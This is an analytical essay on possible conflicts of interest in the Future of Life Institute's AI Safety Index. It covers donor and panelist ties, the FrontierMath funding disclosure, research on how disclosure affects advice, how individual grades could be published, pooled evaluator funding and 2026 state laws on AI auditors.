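| Stanford | 46 | 38 | 21% |

FLI's panel did not favor Anthropic more than the other raters did. Stanford's index, whose aims differ most from FLI's, gave Anthropic almost the same lead. But three companies are far too few for a statistical test, and percentages on such different scales are only roughly comparable. Tallinn's investment and Anthropic's politics might also have made SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, which share FLI's concern about catastrophic risk, sympathetic to the company.

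This kind of test would miss a bias common to all the raters, even if it covered hundreds of companies. Steiner explicitly sets aside the question of whether the democracy indexes share a Western idea of democracy.

### When an overall impression colors every score

A rater can also distort its scores without the influence of money or politics. Agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct often disagree about the same company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) traced this disagreement to differences in what agencies count, how much weight they give it and how they measure it, and found that measurement contributed the most. They also detected a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influences its scores in separate categories. For example, an agency that thinks well of a company's climate policy might score its treatment of workers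 too generously.

Agencies can measure the same practice with different data and reach different answers in good faith, so most of this disagreement isn't evidence of bias toward a payer. The rater effect is a distortion because an agency can learn little about a company's treatment of workers from its climate policy, but the distortion doesn't necessarily serve anyone's interests.

The effect weakens one piece of evidence that FLI's views didn't decide the order of the top four companies. That order stays the same without the Existential Safety and Information Sharing domains, where FLI's views have the most direct influence. This would be strong evidence if panelists judged each domain separately, but a panelist who was impressed by Anthropic's warnings about AI might also read its whistleblowing policy more charitably. FLI's views would then also influence scores in domains that look neutral.

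The published grades suggest that panelists' overall impressions of a company had at most a limited effect on its grades in each area. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- in Current Harms and an F in Existential Safety, and the panel placed OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in Risk Assessment. These differences would not have appeared if one overall impression had decided every grade, although a smaller effect could still have raised or lowered several grades a little. Measuring that effect would require the individual panelists' grades.

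### Which of these cases resemble FLI's?

Much of the evidence on money concerns raters or researchers paid by the company whose product they assess. *Who should pay for ESG ratings?*, published in the Review of Finance, gives one reason for raters to accept such payment. In its model, investors who buy a rating reveal some of its content when they trade on it, because others can learn from the price. This limits how much the rater can earn from investors, and under some conditions charging the rated companies works better. FLI publishes its grades for free and refuses money from AI companies, so it has neither source of income and depends on philanthropy. The most similar cases are therefore those where the interested party is someone other than the rated company.

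| Case | Nearest counterpart at FLI | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers pay for bond ratings | None | FLI takes no money from AI companies |
| Moody's owners invest in rated companies | Tallinn's investment in Anthropic | Outside panelists assign FLI's grades |
| Investors with positions pay for ratings | Donors with a stake in a lab or a quarrel with one | Vitalik Buterin, the main donor, has no known stake in a graded company |
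| FDA advisers have ties to one company | Russell's work for Musk's lawyers | FLI averages grades instead of counting votes |
| Freedom House scores US allies | FLI's support for limits on AI | FLI's aims concern the whole industry more than particular companies |

Freedom House is the closest match overall. Like FLI, it publishes scores in support of a cause, though the match isn't exact because it also scores the United States, whose government has long helped fund it. Its record shows that a rater with a cause can favor one side for years, and that the bias can change while the organization stays the same. From 1989, two successive coordinators of the survey also led Freedom House itself, yet Steiner found weaker evidence of bias in those years than before. Having the same people lead both advocacy and rating evidently didn't make the scores more biased, though the end of the Cold War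 may have hidden an effect by reducing the pressure to favor allies.

FLI's own history allows a rough comparison of the same kind. Its campaigning grew in 2025 and 2026, which should have lowered grades if it made the panel harsher. But OpenAI rose from a D+ in the first edition to a C+ in Winter 2025, and Google DeepMind rose from a D+ to a C. The average for the eight companies in both of the last two editions then fell by 0.16 points, but xAI and DeepSeek account for most of the decline, and none of the top three lost more than 0.07. A harsher standard for everyone would have lowered the leaders' grades more than that, unless they had improved enough to offset it.

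## What would disclosure, published reasons and separate funding change?

Readers can already find most of FLI's ties, but they have to search tax filings, grant pages, a German lobby register and news reports of a trial. Collecting those facts in one place would be the easiest remedy for the suspicion of bias. Publishing more of the grading would take away some of the panelists' privacy, and changing who pays for ratings would require a new institution and probably a law.

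### What a full disclosure would contain

In questions 17 and 18 of its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks each company to describe its financial, governance and commercial ties to every outside evaluator, so that FLI can record all outside testing and judge separately how independent each tester was. FLI's account of its own panel includes no comparable statement of the panelists' ties. The seven biographies list posts, prizes and books, and the only information about conflicts of interest is FLI's assurance that it chose people who have none.

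| Subject | What is public now | What FLI could add to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | FLI's accounts, which name Lightcone for 2025 but not the donor of the large gifts before it | Every large donor, by name and year |
| Donors' and directors' holdings | Anthropic's 2021 announcement that Jaan Tallinn led its funding round | Current stakes in graded companies, in broad bands |
| Grants to panelists' organizations | FLI's grant pages | The amounts, beside each panelist's biography |
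| Panelists' shares and fees | Stuart Russell's fee from Elon Musk's lawyers, in coverage of the trial | Shares that panelists or their close family own, and paid work for or against a graded company |
| Prior positions | Signatures on open letters | A list of relevant petitions and campaigns |
| Recusals | Nothing | Who stood aside, and from which grades |
| Panelists' own word | FLI's general assurance | A signed statement from each panelist, renewed for every edition |

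AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025 for third parties who test AI models, covers some of this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's conditions. Evaluators need access to the model (at least the freedom to put their own questions to it), enough computing power and time, and control over scope, methods and the presentation of results. FLI's panelists have only part of that control. They weight the indicators, but FLI chooses which indicators to use and writes the summary.

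Under AEF-1, people should also not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A panelist with Alphabet shares could therefore not grade Google DeepMind, though one whose pension fund holds some probably could. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Jacob Charnock and colleagues, 2026) takes further minimum conditions from AEF guidance. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and any payment that depends on the outcome.

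The two ties at FLI that look most like conflicts don't fit these rules neatly. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic, but he is an FLI director and doesn't grade the companies. Russell received a fee from lawyers for Musk, who was suing one graded company and owns another. That fee wasn't a shareholding, and it wasn't clearly a commercial tie to a developer.

US accounting rules would probably cover both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that before an audit firm takes on a client, and every year afterward, it must describe in writing all relationships that "may reasonably be thought to bear on" its independence, discuss their possible effects and affirm that it is independent. The rule is vague about which relationships count, but the firm has to judge that itself and sign its conclusion. If FLI's panelists had to do the same, Russell would have had to explain why he thought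 he was free to grade OpenAI despite a fee from Musk's side, and he might have had a good explanation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. It proposes standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit bodies. Robert Trager, an FLI panelist, is a co-author.

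A list of donors doesn't show what the donors want. For example, The Decoder reports that AVERI, the audit institute Miles Brundage leads, has raised $7.5 million, partly from the AI Underwriting Company and partly from employees of leading AI companies. Two people from the AI Underwriting Company also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends that governments clarify insurance coverage for AI risks. Brundage describes the employees as insiders who want more accountability. They may also own shares in their employers, and a reader who knows only that they gave money can't tell which interest is stronger.

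Disclosure can be brief. In a few paragraphs at the front of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), RAND, a US policy research organization, says that it paid for the work from operating income and philanthropic gifts, and where to find a complete list of donors. It also discloses that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the first drafting, a tie few readers would have thought to ask about. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings, but readers have to take this on trust, as they do at FLI.

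Disclosure would mainly burden the panelists. They are volunteers, and some might decline to serve if they had to list their spouses' investments. It would help to ask only about investments in the nine graded companies and to let panelists report amounts in broad ranges.

### OpenAI's late appearance in FrontierMath

The best-known failure of disclosure in AI evaluation involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, released it in November 2024, when the best models could solve about 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch revised its paper that day to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the project.

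Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for the benchmark hadn't known this, and a contractor made their complaint public in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on the forum LessWrong that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. He wrote that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

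Nobody showed that OpenAI had cheated. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%, but there were plausible explanations. The public version differed from the one OpenAI had announced, Epoch was using a newer set of problems, and OpenAI had probably let its model compute for longer. Readers who had just learned about the hidden contract had less reason to accept these explanations.

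OpenAI's access to the benchmark's answers mattered more than its funding, so disclosing the funding alone would have given readers little useful information. For an index, the equivalent is to state what a donor or director can do as well as what they gave. FLI's statement that Tallinn is an ordinary board member would be more useful if FLI also said whether the board sees the index before publication, chooses the panel or approves the executive summary.

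FrontierMath also shows the danger of a contract that restricts disclosure. The standard terms of engagement that Brundage and colleagues want could rule out such restrictions. FLI has no contract with the companies it grades, so they can't limit its disclosures this way, although a donor could in principle ask for anonymity.

### Does disclosure make advice less biased?

Disclosure can backfire even when it is prompt. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance. Each person received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the person's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the second group had to disclose their incentive.

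Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from a high estimate suggested about $20 when their incentive was hidden and about $24 when it was disclosed. After a disclosure, the people receiving the advice discounted it too little, so their estimates were worse than those of people who weren't told about the conflict. The researchers proposed that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may feel that having given a fair warning makes it acceptable to mislead.

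Disclosure worked better under some conditions in later experiments. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose, before giving any advice, whether to have a conflict of interest. Disclosure helped because advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, so that they could say they had none.

Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) tested whether experts use disclosures by randomly giving some of a medical journal's peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements along with the manuscripts. Those reviewers rated the papers about as highly as reviewers who hadn't seen the statements. Perhaps most of the conflicts were harmless, but if expert reviewers can't adjust their ratings for a conflict, there is little reason to expect newspaper readers to do so.

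Grading companies for a safety index is very different from estimating the value of a jar of coins. FLI's panelists earn nothing from their grades and have no reason to adjust them to make up for readers' discounting. The license effect is somewhat more plausible, since a panelist who has declared support for a ban on superintelligence might feel freer to let that view influence the grades. But these panelists' opinions are already well known, so a formal declaration would change little.

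The results from readers apply more directly. Someone who learns about Russell's fee doesn't know whether to add a hundredth of a point or a whole letter grade to OpenAI's score. FLI could give the exact figure by recalculating the grade without his ratings. If the difference were 0.02 points, the fee would hardly matter.

Disclosure would therefore have most of its effect before grading starts. A panelist who has to sign a public statement may turn down a fee or stand aside, and FLI may choose someone else. Disclosure would do less to help readers correct the grades the panel has already given.

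### What outsiders could learn from the separate grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes average grades and some of the reviewers' comments, but not the individual grades. It is also unclear whether every grade has a written reason. The executive summary says reviewers provided justifications, while the fuller account of the method says they had the option to do so.

An average can hide a split. Anthropic's D+ in Existential Safety could come from four panelists who all gave it a D+. It could equally come from two who gave a C+, one who gave a D- and one who gave an F, since

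$$\frac{2.3+2.3+0.7+0}{4}\approx 1.33$$

is also a D+. In the first case the panel agrees that Anthropic's preparations are poor. In the second, half the panel thinks they are passable and one member thinks they are worthless, and the D+ is nobody's opinion. A reader would want to know which it was, and FLI could say so by printing the highest and lowest grade in each domain.

Outsiders could also test whether one panelist decides a result. If a domain's average is $\bar g$ and $n$ people graded it, removing a panelist who gave the grade $g_p$ changes the average by

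$$\frac{\bar g-g_p}{n-1}$$

Suppose seven panelists graded OpenAI in one domain, averaging 2.1, and one of them gave an F. Without that F, the domain average would rise by 0.35 points and OpenAI's overall score by about 0.06, to 2.34, which is a C+ instead of a C. FLI could repeat this calculation, leaving out each panelist in turn, and publish only each company's lowest and highest resulting overall scores, without naming anyone. Readers could then see whether a single conflicted panelist could have changed a grade, but not how Russell or anyone else had voted.

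The spread of the grades would also let FLI attach a margin of error to each score. If panelists typically differ by half a grade point and seven grade each domain, the margin on a company's overall score would be about

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{7\times 6}}\approx 0.08$$

points, assuming that their errors are unrelated from one person and one domain to the next. They aren't, so the true margin would be larger. Even 0.08 is several times the 0.03 points that OpenAI lost between the winter and summer editions. Newspapers might then have reported that OpenAI's grade was unchanged.

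The spread can't show why panelists differ. To find out, outsiders would need each panelist's full set of grades, under a label such as "Panelist A" that stays the same across companies and domains. If Panelist A grades all nine companies half a letter lower than the other panelists do, the panelist is strict and the ranking is unaffected. Mistral's complaint about bias against open models looks much stronger if only Mistral and DeepSeek get these lower grades. The same records would show whether panelists who grade Anthropic generously in one domain also do so in unrelated ones.

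Readers still couldn't tell from anonymous grades whether the panelists with the strongest opinions on AI risk give the lowest marks, because they would need to know who gave each grade. FLI could give the named grades to an outside statistician, who would publish only the result. That result would be rough, because with seven panelists the correlation between opinions and grades would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Including all eleven people who have ever served on the panel would lower that threshold to about 0.6.

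These tests would show how much each grade depends on individual panelists, and Mistral's F might well turn out to be unanimous. But none of them can detect a bias that all the panelists share.

### Reasons and replies

With the panelists' full written reasons, readers could learn things that the grades don't show. Readers can't currently tell how much credit, if any, Z.ai received for its chief executive's signature on the Superintelligence Statement. They also can't tell whether panelists counted Anthropic's broken promise to pause once or three times, or whether they marked Mistral down for releasing its models openly or for failing to test them first. A sentence or two explaining each grade would answer most of these questions. Readers could also check FLI's summaries against what the panelists wrote.

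Requiring a reason also makes it harder to give a careless grade, but writing reasons takes time. A panelist who graded all nine companies in all six domains would have to write 54 explanations, and volunteers would probably start to copy and paste. FLI could require reasons only for grades that differ from the panel's average by a full letter, which are also the ones readers would most want explained.

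Company replies would test the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving companies a set period to respond to an evaluator's final findings and keeping any unresolved dispute visible in the record. Brundage and colleagues likewise want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining influence over the conclusions. FLI's survey lets companies give their input before the grading, while a reply printed beside the grades would let them respond once they know what they are disputing.

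Letting companies reply in the index would also put some pressure on them. If Google DeepMind had a page and a deadline, it would have to name the safety work it thinks raters overlook or leave the page blank. Companies might use the page for advertising, or send lawyers to argue about every indicator. A word limit and a rule that replies may dispute facts but not grades would help.

| What FLI could publish | What outsiders could test | Risk to panelists |
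|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest grade in each domain | Whether an average hides a split | Very small |
| Range of scores with each panelist removed in turn | Whether one person decides a grade or rank | Small |
| Each panelist's grades under a fixed label | Whether a panelist is strict with everyone or with one company | Readers may guess who it is |
| Full written reasons | Whether contested indicators affected the grade | Style and expertise may identify the writer |
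| Company replies | Whether the evidence is wrong or incomplete | None |

### Why panelists may want confidentiality

Panelists have good reasons not to want their grades published under their names. Professors send students to work at the labs and may need access to the labs' models for their research. Yi Zeng grades three Chinese companies while working in China. OpenAI has subpoenaed FLI and the group Sneha Revanur leads, though the subpoenas were about funding and contacts rather than grades. A panelist who expects a company to read each of their grades may give it a D instead of an F.

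Removing the names wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the panel is small. FLI assigns domains by expertise, so anyone who knows the panelists could reasonably guess which of them graded, say, technical safety research and skipped whistleblowing. A distinctive complaint in a written reason would make a panelist even easier to identify. Publishing the range of scores with each panelist removed in turn is the safest choice, and it addresses the most pressing question about conflicts, which is how much any one panelist affects the score.

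Forum AI, a company that supplies experts to evaluate AI, by contrast uses no anonymous raters. *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that people with public reputations are harder to capture or pressure. The company is describing its own product, but the argument is reasonable, and FLI partly follows it. Its panelists are named publicly, so they have reputations to protect, but the public can't trace a particular grade to any of them.

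Publishing who gave which grade could also bias some grades. Revanur leads a campaign for AI regulation, and she would know while grading that its supporters might be disappointed to see her give OpenAI a B. Confidentiality protects her from pressure from those supporters as well as from the companies. It also protects a panelist who depends on FLI for grants, provided that FLI's staff don't pay attention to who gave which grade. The staff do see the grades, because they calculate the averages, so having an outside administrator collect the grades would protect panelists better.

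### A common fund for evaluators

The main remedy researchers propose for evaluators hired by the labs is to separate the payer from the rater. Tech Policy Press' earlier *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* asked the frontier companies to pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It argued that philanthropy was too unpredictable and small to support the field. But companies that join voluntarily can leave when they dislike the results.

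Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Their plan, published in November 2026, is for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are licensed bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. It would work as follows:

1. A law requires AI companies to pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation they need.
2. A fund administrator, in whose governance neither companies nor evaluators have a role, collects the money.
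3. Qualified evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan of what they will test and how.
4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and follow recusal rules picks the evaluator, first on competence and only then on price.
5. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the findings are.

A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't choose one it expected to be lenient. A separate body would decide which organizations qualify as IVOs and would recheck some of their work. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, since they might affect its later choices.

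Parts of this arrangement exist elsewhere. US drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992, and public companies fund the board that oversees their auditors. By contrast, Meta voluntarily funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Facebook and Instagram remove. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board's first six years, so it can't take that money back. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board depends on Meta to refill the trust.

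The cost would be small for the largest companies. AVERI hopes to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff. Split equally among the nine companies in FLI's index, that would be about $1.4 million each, or less than 0.3% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The hard part would be passing the law and setting up the bodies, most of which, by the paper's own account, don't exist yet.

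No company chooses or pays FLI's panel, so FLI doesn't have the problem that a fund of this kind would solve. Adan and colleagues study how much control evaluators have over the resources they need. They count philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control, because a donor can't withdraw them at will, and credits from technology companies as only partly so. By that measure, FLI has more financial freedom than most organizations that test AI models.

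Funding is only part of what an evaluator needs, however. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed an evaluation but did not control its computing power, data, funding or model access had at most partial independence. FLI controls its money and its criteria, but it can see only what the labs disclose, and changing its funding would not alter that.

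### Conflicts of opinion are harder to contain

Kalkar and colleagues admit that their fund deals only with financial conflicts of interest. They write that disclosure and recusal can manage these, but that political and ideological conflicts are "harder to identify and contain", and they leave those to further research. Their definition of neutrality allows evaluators to have values and views about AI as long as these don't determine the findings in advance, but nobody has a test for whether a view has done so.

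They also propose a division of labor that might help, in which lawmakers decide which risks need checking, standards bodies write the criteria, and evaluators only apply them. FLI does the first two jobs itself and picks the people who do the third. If a standards body wrote the criteria, FLI would lose its most direct way of favoring companies that agree with it. But if that body considered Existential Safety too speculative and dropped it, FLI would be publishing an index that leaves out its main concern.

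The people who run a fund have opinions as well. Kalkar and colleagues think current plans for IVOs focus too much on catastrophic risk and too little on everyday harm, and they conclude that evaluation can't be left to the AI industry and one "ideological camp alone". They work for organizations that evaluate AI, and one of the paper's recommendations is a testing project that two of them organize. A fund they designed would probably pay for more work on how AI affects schools, workplaces and people with disabilities. That could be a better use of the money, but it would still reflect their opinion about which harms matter. Critics who now object to FLI's priorities would instead argue about who sits on the allocation committee.

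One of the proposed payment rules is relevant to advocacy bias. Evaluators would earn no more for finding many failures than for finding few, so they would have no financial reason to be harsh. But FLI's panelists are already unpaid, and no payment rule could remove the advantage a campaigning organization gets from low grades.

Kalkar and colleagues also cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that evaluators and lab employees share social circles and ideas about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture". Evaluators who think like the people they are checking might be too gentle, which differs from the usual complaint about FLI. Panelists and the heads of three labs signed the same statement on extinction risk, which fits this warning. Separate funding would not remove the group's blind spots if the fund hired only from this circle.

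### What the new state laws require

California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws in 2026 on who checks AI systems or the companies that build them. Connecticut's law starts a pilot in which the state can select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. The table covers the California and Illinois laws, based on summaries by Kalkar and colleagues.

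| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires on independence | Does it bind an index like FLI's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | Organizations that want the state to designate them as IVOs | They must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | No, because applying is voluntary |
| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | AI auditors | They must register with the state by 2029; the summary mentions no test of independence | Probably not, because FLI doesn't sell audits |
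| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Large frontier developers and the auditors they use | Auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies | No, because it applies to audits that developers commission |

SB 813 lets evaluators earn a state credential but doesn't require any company to use them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, starting January 1, 2028. AVERI, which wants more such audits, endorsed SB 315.

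The Illinois law does not fully remove the conflict of interest. If a developer commissions its own audit, it presumably also chooses and pays the auditor, who will want to be hired again the next year. "Financially independent" would then mean that the auditor cannot own shares in the client but can still be paid by it. A pooled fund for paying auditors would close that gap, but none of these laws appears to create one.

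Legislators have so far concentrated on ties to the AI industry, a conflict they can define. The summaries don't mention evaluators' opinions or donors either. In Illinois, an audit firm with no financial stake in a frontier company could apparently qualify whether its founder campaigns for a ban on superintelligence or thinks the danger is a fantasy. A proposed law in Ohio would also make a license depend on independence from the AI industry.

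### What an index nobody commissioned could borrow

FLI's index falls outside this system. No company hired FLI, no agency licensed it, and it has no right to enter a lab. The index also grades developers as a whole, whereas Kalkar and colleagues want each of an IVO's findings to apply to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and never to a developer or brand in general. Brundage and colleagues disagree, arguing that auditors should examine the whole company because its management and security can cause harm even if each model passes its tests. FLI could use that argument to defend company-wide grades, though Brundage and colleagues would base such judgments on confidential records.

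Some of the proposed rules would work without a license or a contract. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their plan before testing begins and to justify any later change. FLI could publish its list of companies, its indicators and its rules for collecting evidence before it collects any. A critic would then find it harder to claim that FLI had added Mistral, or an indicator on military use, because it knew what headline would follow. The only real drawback is less flexibility, since an important new issue might come up after the plan was public. FLI could still add that issue with an explanation.

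Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, an evaluator could also report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and would state openly what the company had withheld. FLI's panelists can leave a comment to that effect, but the letter grade still gives missing information a numerical score. An F for whistleblowing might mean that a company punishes employees who speak up, or that nobody outside the company knows how it treats them. A separate mark for "could not assess" would distinguish the two. But FLI couldn't simply leave such items out of the average, because companies with something to hide would then have an incentive to withhold information. It could instead publish two scores, one that counts missing information as failure and one that excludes it, so that readers could see the difference.

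A common fund could work for donors too. Philanthropists who own shares in Anthropic, or who want to avoid appearing to steer a rater, could give to a fund whose administrator chooses which raters to support. The fund might then consider a team that no single donor would, such as one that thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated and wants to grade the labs on something else. The administrator's views would strongly influence these choices, so the fund would help only if its selection committee included people who disagree about AI risk. Kalkar and colleagues set aside part of their fund for new entrants and separate grant decisions from contract awards, and a donors' fund could do the same.

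The laws may eventually also give FLI better evidence. From 2028, the audit summaries that Illinois requires should give panelists an account from someone who has had access to a lab's records. Panelists could then compare the lab's survey answers with the auditor's findings. They would also have to decide how far to trust an auditor the lab had hired, and they could sensibly start with FLI's questions about evaluators' ties.
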